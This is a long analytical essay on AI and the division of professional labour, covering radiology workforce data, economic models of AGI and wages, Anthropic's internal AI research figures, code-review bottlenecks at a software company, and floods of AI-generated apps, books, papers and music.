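An AI may not need to take responsibility for its own work, since the law has moved responsibility from individuals to firms before. In 1916, New York's highest court held the carmaker Buick liable to a driver hurt when a wooden wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and another firm had made the wheel, but the court thought Buick should have inspected it. Nobody had to identify the worker at fault. A company that sells AI legal advice could similarly accept liability for mistakes and insure against them, if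 regulators let it.

Accountability can also protect a profession while protecting few of its jobs. Garfield's named solicitors are accountable for what its system produces, but a handful of them can answer for thousands of letters. In American radiology, by contrast, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. This creates much more work for professionals, because the requirement applies to every scan rather than to every firm.

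Liability does not make work any less standard. In English medical negligence cases since 1957, doctors have generally had a defence if a responsible body of their colleagues would have done the same thing, which rewards common practice. A professional who spends the day checking and signing AI drafts is also doing something close to factory inspection. Liability is therefore a much better reason to expect professionals to stay than to expect their work to remain a craft.

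Abbott's explanation of the rules is less flattering. He thought professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning control over a type of problem, and press their claims in law, public opinion and the workplace. A licence protects clients from quacks, but it also keeps other occupations out. Work that requires very little inference is especially hard to defend, because outsiders can see that it follows a routine.

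On this view, the boundary can shift long before the law does. Faulconbridge and colleagues note that anyone can now ask a chatbot for legal advice, and that other occupations can use one to do work that professionals regard as their own. They also explain that professional firms have stayed so unlike factories because they needed little capital, so partners could own them without outside investors, and because clients were paying for individual expertise, so nobody thought it necessary to systematise the work. AI challenges both conditions. It is still unclear how firms will respond, since many were experimenting with AI before committing to it in everyday work.

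### Radiology after ten years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 he clarified that he had meant only image analysis. Gans, who was in the audience, argues that Hinton's forecast about the task was within his expertise, but that his advice about training depended on many things outside it.

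The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10 per cent, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Britain also has too few radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every department answered, puts the shortage at 32 per cent, or about 2,300 consultants. The College represents radiologists, and the shortage figure depends on its own estimate of how many the country needs, but its growth figures do not. Over five years, complex scans increased by 5.9 per cent a year and the workforce that reads them by 3.9 per cent, so the number of complex scans per radiologist rose by about 10 per cent.

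Growing demand therefore explains much of what happened. AI may have added to that demand, because some approved tools make scanning faster and cheaper. The Harvard economist David Cutler, however, argued in 2026 that falling use of imaging had eased the need for radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*. The Neiman Health Policy Institute replied in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) that the main study he relied on ended in 2016. The institute is the research arm of the American College of Radiology, which has an interest in the answer, but waiting times support its side. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation rose by 177 per cent for Medicare patients between 2014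 and 2024.

AI has saved radiologists little work, and demand doesn't explain why. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use it, and more than half use it to help interpret images. Of these, nearly three-quarters told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload. The usual explanation is that radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, but if AI did the reading, they should at least have more time for this other work.

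The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison quotes, said in 2025 that he knew of no specific task at which radiologists beat AI. He wondered whether economists were wrong to treat jobs as bundles of tasks. He suspected that most people would deny that their own job could be broken up into tasks, but find it plausible for jobs they understand less well.

The most likely reason for the small savings is that a doctor still reads every scan. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even a model that is more accurate on average makes some mistakes a human would not, so somebody has to evaluate each of its decisions. If that takes about as long as reading the scan, the final reading remains the slowest stage and limits the output of the whole process. AI may be more useful for drafting reports. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, says his company's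 software saves radiologists close to an hour a shift by writing the conclusions of their reports, and the College also thinks report drafting is one of the most promising uses.

Hospitals could still divide up radiologists' work. One proposal in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* is to sort scans by complexity, with AI handling some and radiologists others. American hospitals would have little reason to do this while Medicare pays only for scans that a physician has read, but Congress or the agency that runs Medicare could change that rule.

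Hinton's forecast was wrong about employment, but radiologists still work at a factory pace. Before he founded his company in 2018, Chang spent a decade reading 150 to 200 studies on every night shift, or one every three or four minutes if a shift lasted ten hours. The busiest quarter of American radiologists now read about 31 per cent more studies than in 2018, according to *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* in Radiology Business.

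## The cases that AI undoes the division of labour or removes the worker

Ford split jobs into tiny steps and then needed thousands of people to perform them. Some writers expect AI to change professional work enormously but think the factory is the wrong comparison, because in their view AI will either undo the division of labour or remove the worker. If specialist help becomes cheap, one person can again carry a project from start to finish, as a craftsman did. If machines can do every step, employers may not need a worker at all.

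### One person with a staff of agents

In *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2026) predicts that by 2050 most people will command workforces of AI agents larger than today's biggest multinational companies. The agents would design products, write code and negotiate with suppliers while their owner sleeps. Brynjolfsson divides almost every valuable task into asking the right question, carrying out the steps and evaluating the result. AI is getting extremely good at carrying out the steps, and when one thing becomes cheap, the things used with it become more valuable. He therefore expects many workers to become "Chief Question Officers", who decide what to ask and judge whether the agents have succeeded.

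Microsoft makes a similar argument about cost. Adam Smith's logic made narrow specialists valuable, so firms depended on a small supply of them. Microsoft thinks the marginal cost of creating a "specialist" is now approaching zero, since a company can set up an agent for, say, import duties whenever it needs one. It expects small organisations to start competing with giants. Microsoft sells such agents, and Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which advises companies on using AI, so both have a commercial interest in the forecast.

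There is some evidence from programming that AI undoes the division of labour. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers did. They had chosen their own tasks and presumably avoided hopeless ones, so this doesn't mean that an accountant can build whatever an engineer can. An accountant may no longer need to be a programmer to make an accounting tool, but knowledge of accounting still helps, since people who knew the subject of the task succeeded more often.

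AI may make experts more specialised. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues in which AI displaces routine workers and pushes experts towards the unexplored edges of their fields.

Whether one person should do a whole job depends on the cost of idle skill and the cost of hand-offs. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, each task has a skill cost and a time cost, and a specialist's pay for the task is one multiplied by the other. Someone who does two tasks needs both skills the whole time, so the employer pays for the total skill multiplied by the total time. This is Babbage's point about the lone pin-maker. Splitting the job avoids that expense but adds a hand-off. Here are some invented figures:

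| | One person does both tasks | Two specialists and a hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI: each task has skill cost 3 and time cost 4, and the hand-off costs 6 | 6 × 8 = 48 | 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 |
| AI cuts each task to skill cost 1 and time cost 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 |
| AI also cuts the hand-off to 2 | 8 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

In the model, the employer splits the job's two tasks between workers before AI. Once AI makes both tasks quicker and easier, the employer pays for little unused skill and the hand-off becomes the largest cost, so one person does both tasks. But if AI can also brief the next worker, splitting the job becomes cheaper again. The model does not determine which effect is larger, so that has to be measured.

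Even when one person takes on a whole project, this is not quite a return to craft, because a craftsman made the thing himself. Brynjolfsson's question officer plans and inspects the work while others carry it out, which is the position Taylor wanted for managers. In Microsoft's description, which is closer still to Taylor, leaders define what "good" looks like, measure the agents against that standard, fix the shortfalls and then raise the standard. The division of labour between people shrinks, but much of it reappears between the person and the software, and between agents.

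### Products for a single user

Ford's machines were poorly suited to made-to-order work because they repaid their cost only by making huge numbers of the same car. A general AI model also has an enormous fixed cost, but every task it does helps to repay it, whatever the task is. If a model cost $2 billion to train and did 200 billion tasks, training would add one cent to the cost of each, whether the tasks were identical or all different. Economists call the saving from making different things with the same equipment an economy of scope.

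Users still have to cover the cost of each new design. Kinkead's record-keeping application would once have cost at least $5,000 and now costs less than $100. If each user brings in $20 after running costs, the old version would have needed at least 250 users to break even, while the new one needs at most five, or a single user who values it at $100. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model with one large market and one niche market. Once a firm can copy its AI workers, the price in the large market falls to the cost of running the AI, and the niche becomes profitable to serve.

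Customers also have less reason to keep the software they bought because, as the marketing writer Seth Godin points out, writing new software is often easier than maintaining old software.

Usage fees leave out the cost of checking, though. When thousands of people use the same payroll program, their complaints expose its mistakes, and the supplier spreads the cost of fixing them over every customer. A program with one user has only that person to find its mistakes. Made-to-order output therefore makes most sense when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, as with a script that indexes a book. For payroll, a shared product may remain the better choice even if writing a private one costs nothing.

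### Flexible specialisation

People have predicted a move away from mass production before. In *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984), the economist Michael Piore and the political scientist Charles Sabel argued that mass production had not won on efficiency alone, and that the economic troubles of the 1970s had reopened the choice. They called the alternative flexible specialisation, in which skilled workers would use general-purpose machines to make small batches of products that kept changing. Their best-known example was northern and central Italy, where networks of small firms made textiles, clothing and machinery. Computer-controlled machine tools helped such firms switch products by loading a new program.

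The economist Bennett Harrison replied in *Lean and Mean* (1994) that large companies had spread production among small suppliers while keeping control of it. A workshop with skilled staff and varied work could still depend on one big customer for nearly all its orders.

### The standard part may have moved into the model

Harrison's argument also applies to AI, except that the small firm now depends on its supplier. A one-person company that makes something different for every client rents the AI models that do its specialist work from one of a few companies, which can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. The company's products vary, but the model used to make them is more standardised than any machine Ford owned, because its competitors and firms in unrelated trades use the same one.

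*The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes how firms that rely on such a model stop maintaining the skill themselves and keep up by buying the next release. The obvious objection is that every general-purpose technology has put skill into machines, and nobody regrets the loss of in-house typesetters. The paper concedes most of an earlier draft's main claim to this objection, but still argues that maintaining the shared model requires people who practise the work. If every firm leaves that practice to others, the only people left doing it are the vendor's contractors and those who still work unaided. Mercor's 30,000 contractors suggest that AI companies already pay for this practice.

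The ownership problem appears in the optimistic accounts too. In *Organizing Intelligence*, once copies of an AI work together well enough, a single giant AI firm ends up supplying the large market as demand grows. Brynjolfsson warns that a handful of firms or governments could use AI to centralise control. He uses the term "Turing Trap" for the temptation to use AI merely to imitate and replace people, which pushes down wages and concentrates power.

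How much this matters to the one-person company probably depends on how easily it can switch. A company that can move to a rival's model in an afternoon can leave if its vendor raises prices, but the vendor can charge more if the company's records, procedures and agents all depend on its system. Microsoft recommends connecting agents to a firm's data, systems and guardrails, which would make them more useful but harder to replace.

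Cheap production doesn't guarantee small producers any customers. Godin thinks a competitor's new software poses little threat to an organisation at the centre of a network, because people stay where the other people are.

### When machines can do every essential task

Ford's assembly line needed little skill, but it needed a worker at every station. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what would happen to wages if production no longer needed people. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that computers can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

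In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is L + Q/α, where L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute devoted to the work, and α is the compute needed to match one hour of a person's time. Because the two terms are added, compute can always replace people's hours, at a rate of α units per hour.

Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. If bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, doesn't expand, the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises sharply. Supplementary work can stay fixed without either happening. His possible examples include hospitality, literature, design, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

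He concludes that compute will eventually do all the bottleneck work. If AI did the science and left energy entirely to people, compute would keep growing while the number of people did not, so science would outpace energy and the shortage of energy would limit production. An extra unit of energy would become so valuable that somebody would move compute into producing it. People could still specialise in energy if that were their comparative advantage, the work they do relatively well, but their work would be supplementary, meaning that production would no longer depend on it.

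An hour of human work would then be worth no more than the compute it saves. Suppose that matching an hour of an auditor's work takes 20 units of compute, and each unit could add $2 to output elsewhere. No employer will pay the auditor more than $40 an hour. That limit stays at $40 even if more compute makes the economy a hundred times larger. Suppose also that all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute. Workers receive at most half of all income when the economy has 100 units of actual compute, and at most 1 per cent when it has 9,900, although nobody's pay has fallen.

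Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay workers as a whole at least that much. This argument fails if the zone had to compete with AI companies for land or energy. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of such resources.

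The guarantee covers workers as a group, so particular professions could still lose heavily. In one version of the transition, firms automate each task as soon as a method exists. When the last task that uses a skill is automated, pay for that skill drops at once to the cost of the compute, because the old wage partly reflected how few people had the skill. Well-paid specialists would probably see the largest drops in pay.

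Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In their model, human work consists of small tasks of differing complexity, and machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers for the remaining tasks.

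The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares the final wage bill with that of an economy without compute, and he too allows wages to fall sharply from a peak along the way.

Fortune (2026) reported that, in Restrepo's view, most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo himself writes, more cautiously, that much of today's work "may never be automated". This is not entirely good news for the people who do that work. It isn't automated because plenty of people can do it and their pay is too low to justify using compute instead.

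### Anthropic's figures on its own work

If AI is going to replace people in knowledge work, the change should show up early at the companies that build it. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits.

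Code is only part of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates, using ratings from the company's own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while AI does most of the work, according to 杨's Chinese news report *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* (2026). Claude collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, even with about 30,000 agents running at once, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

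These shares are much easier to interpret than the figures for output. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and TecStudio's headline treats this as productivity. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had called an earlier eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company suspects the true figure was lower.

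METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

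These measures come from different months and count different things, but the multiple shrinks as the measure gets closer to the company's goal of better models. Part of the reason is probably that human review of code, which limits software factories, has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too.

### Setting aims and checking results

People may remain scarce because somebody has to decide what the agents should do and whether they did it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was scored as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own result and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000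 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also tested judgement directly by taking 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course and asking various models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time in April, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

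Outside tests support this more cautious reading. According to Globaia, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

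Employers can need people for this without needing many of them. Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and that in the future it considers most likely, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Unless demand for the work grew in proportion, most of the other workers would have to find different work.

A bottleneck also gives a company a strong reason to automate it. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and calculates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. StrongDM's dark factory already leaves the checking to AI. Restrepo's model predicts this, since compute goes wherever a shortage of human work is holding everything else back. Anthropic suspects that models may also acquire judgement about what to research, as they have acquired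 other skills they once lacked.

People might keep some of this work by accepting lower pay. *Organizing Intelligence* notes that they can stay cost-effective alongside a more capable AI if their wages reflect their productivity relative to it and still beat their other options. Along one path in its model, people remain in mixed firms but make up a shrinking share of the workforce.

Setting the aim is the part of the work that people seem least likely to lose, because the aims are theirs. It is less clear that anyone will pay them for it. In a divorce, for example, the client already sets the aim of the case, and she pays for the work rather than being paid.

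## Does more output mean more useful output?

AI has made many kinds of professional output cheap to produce, but people disagree about how much of the extra output is useful. Those who see AI as a new industrial revolution expect useful output to rise steeply, as car production did, although Loy thinks much of the extra software will be junk. If Garicano is right that the tasks in many jobs are hard to separate, useful output should rise much less, because the work that still needs a person will limit how much gets finished. Labour process theorists would expect measured output to rise wherever managers set a target, whether or not customers benefit. In Restrepo's model, a shortage of human work limits production only until firms automate that work.

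Nobody can measure usefulness directly. Researchers instead look at whether the extra work gets finished and whether anybody uses it.

### A company that ordered twice as many code changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company emailed several hundred engineers and set them the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of code changes each engineer got accepted per month. Colleagues normally review a proposed change, known as a pull request, before it joins the main program. The company was already keen on AI and did not limit staff spending on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of its developers and 196,212 of their code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

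Developers who took up AI early were already far more productive than the rest, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, then subtracted any change over the same months among the developers' colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output hardly changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more, to about one and a half times the old level on the researchers' main estimate. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for all developers at once. AI may have caused that too, through better models or AI reviewers that everybody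 shared, but the data aren't enough to establish this.

The developers don't seem to have split their changes into smaller ones to meet the target, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer roughly doubled, while bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The faster growth in fixes could mean that AI-written code had more faults, or that developers finally got round to fixing old ones. He and colleagues didn't have the records to determine which.

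AI was also fairly cheap. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times. That is roughly $45 for each extra change, not counting other tools or people's time.

Much of that time was reviewers' time. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI programs rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The remaining human review also became less detailed. The share of changes that people commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while they continued to approve about half of all changes without comment.

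The number of changes people reviewed more than doubled. But if the 89 per cent figure applied in early 2025, the number that no person looked at grew about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, so quality did not collapse. This is a blunt measure, because developers usually revert a change when it visibly breaks something, and a badly designed change that works can stay in place for years. HumanLayer took months to discover what was wrong with its unread code. Because developers made more changes, the flat rate also meant more failures in total, with about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as before.

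He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case and don't claim to know what the extra features were worth to its customers. Even at this company, the gain was concentrated in projects started since 2022, where AI raised output by about 44 per cent. In older code, the estimated increase was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From code to finished software

Accepted changes are only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether extra code turns into software that people can download. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts many of the world's software projects, across three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the programmer supervises, and autonomous agents work on a task alone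 and then propose a change.

The researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier. They didn't use non-adopters from the same year because many of them were probably using AI in private. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the first burst of experimenting.

| Stage | Autocomplete alone | All three kinds of tool |
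|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | about 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | about 30% |

Lines of code exaggerate the gain, since AI tends to write wordier programs than people do. But the increase also shrinks between stages that wordiness doesn't affect, such as commits and releases.

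Some of the effect on commits may come from timing, because people often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, were making 23 per cent more commits months later. Even if that whole increase came from timing, most of AI's effect would remain. The figure for releases is less certain. It adds separate estimates for autocomplete and interactive agents, and it leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves.

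Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's store from 2023 to early 2025. By April 2026 they were adding about 100,000. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026. A long decline in new Android apps also stopped.

Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total for Apple and Android was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the total for Chrome kept falling. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

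The new apps may be worse, or users may simply have no more time for apps. The data can't show which explanation is right. They also exclude software that isn't published in app stores, such as companies' internal tools and personal scripts, where Griffith expected easier coding to be most useful. So the study is good evidence against a boom in consumer apps, but it doesn't rule out a large rise in useful private software.

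### The weak link

Economists call the slowest or least productive stage of a process its weak link, because it limits the output of the whole. A restaurant that doubles the speed of its kitchen won't serve twice as many diners if its waiters can't keep up.

Demirer and colleagues express this as a formula. Suppose that AI multiplies the work arriving at some stage by A, while the human effort at that stage stays the same. The stage's output then grows by a factor G:

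G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the weight of the incoming work, so for small changes, 1 per cent more incoming work raises the stage's output by θ per cent. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far extra incoming work can make up for a shortage of human effort. If σ is large, plenty of one can replace the other. If it is close to zero, the two have to come in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which is near the bicycle end. That makes ρ equal to −3:

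G = [θ/A³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

In a single-stage illustration, AI drafts contracts, a person checks them and the two inputs have equal weights (θ = 0.5). Doubling the number of drafts gives 0.5/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625 inside the brackets, so G is 1.21 and the total rises by 21 per cent. Ten times as many drafts raise it by only 26 per cent. As A grows, the first term approaches zero and G approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so no increase in drafting can raise the total by more than 26 per cent.

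The equal weights are only for convenience. The researchers' best fit puts θ at about 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59 per cent. But code must pass through five further stages before it becomes a release, and the gain shrinks at each one. If autocomplete produces 228 per cent more lines, applying the formula once per stage gives 54 per cent more files, 30 per cent more commits and 9 per cent more releases. The measured increases were 51, 36 and 10 per cent. In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent if people still did everything else unaided.

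Autonomous agents did better than this because they also help with later stages. They raised commits by 34 per cent but pull requests by 72 per cent, since they write the pull requests too.

Automating verification would remove the limit on useful output. In the model, a person who spends h hours reviewing can check φh units of AI output, and anything beyond that is useless. As AI improves, its work takes less time to check, so φ rises. With full automation, φ becomes unlimited and AI's work counts without anybody reading it. In the contract example, a firm that already produces ten times as many drafts would gain almost nothing from producing more. If it doubled its checking capacity, total output would go from 1.26 to about 2.5 times the original level. If AI made checking capacity ten times as large too, output would reach ten times the original level.

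The software company partly achieved this with its AI reviewers, as Restrepo's model would predict. The ceiling itself supports Garicano's view that, for now, a little more human judgement is worth more than a lot more drafting.

The estimate of 0.25 is much less solid than the pattern behind it. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five measurements from a tool that programmers adopted in 2022, assumed that every stage works alike, and describe the exercise as suggestive. The formula also holds human effort fixed at each stage, though a firm could move people to the weakest one. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to form smaller teams and shift resources towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. The app store evidence suggests a later limit that managers can't fix by moving staff,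 because customers have only so many hours to use apps.

### Books

Anyone can publish an e-book on Amazon without an editor's approval, so books show what happens when almost nobody checks the output before it goes on sale. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that new releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020 to 2022 to more than 300,000 a month by late 2025.

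For *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Reimers and Waldfogel ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 randomly chosen books. The software found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but it found some in more than 60 per cent of new titles at times during 2025. Books with AI text had lower star ratings, and far fewer people rated them. The number of ratings is the researchers' main measure of how many people read a book.

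Readers can still gain from a large increase in new books, even if most are poor. Suppose the number of new books in a category doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the mix of good and bad stays the same. The book that used to be 100th best would now be about 200th, so the top 100 would be better. If average quality falls at the same time, some or all of that gain disappears. NBER reports that the top 100 new books in each category and month were no better than before, but the books ranked below them were better.

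Reimers and Waldfogel use this to calculate consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay. They estimate that AI books raised it by about 7 per cent in 2025, when more than half of new titles contained AI text. Their estimates have been falling. In January 2026 they thought that AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half, but the latest version of their paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain as modest. All of these figures depend on a simple model of how readers choose books.

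AI does not account for the whole gap in quality, because inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had sold poorly, were more likely to use it. Among books by the same author, the gap was just over a third as large. Authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since 2023, so the increase in new books has not driven them out.

Authors may still be earning less per book. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all self-published. They then matched the novels to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles but only 12 per cent of early sales. Their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026.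 The highest-earning one made $643,000. None of the books disclosed any AI use.

In the study, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These figures probably overstate the damage, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. The first quarter has only new titles, while later quarters also include older ones that have mostly stopped selling, so revenue per book would fall over time even in a market without AI.

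Chakrabarty and colleagues have a better test, comparing what books earned up to 90 days after release. Earnings fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. For books with no AI text they fell in seven, so the drop doesn't just come from adding weak AI books to the average. The exception was the fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror genre, where AI arrived latest and human-written books earned 35 per cent more. This fits with AI books taking sales from the rest, although genres can go out of fashion for other reasons, and earnings rose in 2024 before they fell.

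The two studies are compatible because readers can gain slightly from more choice while the average author gets a smaller share of the money. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI pictures on an image marketplace crowded out the production of non-AI pictures, even though the quality and variety of what customers bought went up.

### Papers and songs

Scientific papers have far fewer readers than novels, and most of those readers are busy writing papers themselves. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post work before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152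 that month, Times Higher Education reported in November.

A limit like this restrains only people who would otherwise have submitted three or more papers. It probably does little if the growth comes from many researchers each submitting one extra paper, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns as the submitter. arXiv had little choice, because it can't judge the papers themselves. When arXiv tightened its treatment of review articles and position papers, The Decoder explained that the site lacked the resources for thorough quality checks and would rely more on outside peer review.

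Peer reviewers are under the same pressure. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the committee limited authors to five submissions each, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and asked for a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665.

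The video is a new kind of check. Reviewers could once assume that whoever wrote a correct proof understood it, but AI means they no longer can. A paper that nobody understands may still be true and even useful, but other researchers will find it much harder to build on.

The gap between output and use is widest in music. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, and up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, played by automated accounts to collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still that high, AI tracks make up well under 1 per cent of genuine listening.

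Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners rarely come across them by accident. Their small share of listening therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people don't want AI music. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell readers. This may partly explain why AI novels have a far larger share of sales than AI songs have of listening. A platform's rules can determine how much of the extra output reaches anybody, regardless of its quality.

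Amazon also limits how many books an author can upload in a day. For Amazon, as for arXiv and STOC, counting submissions is much easier than judging them, but the count doesn't show which are an author's best work and which are filler.

### Is AI review a kind of factory inspection?

The software company's AI reviewers could look like the modern equivalent of the women who picked out Babbage's bad pins. Both check work that others produced, which lets the rest of production run faster. The AI reviewers have one advantage over factory inspection, which is that they can read every change. Telephone companies inspected only samples because inspecting every part cost too much.

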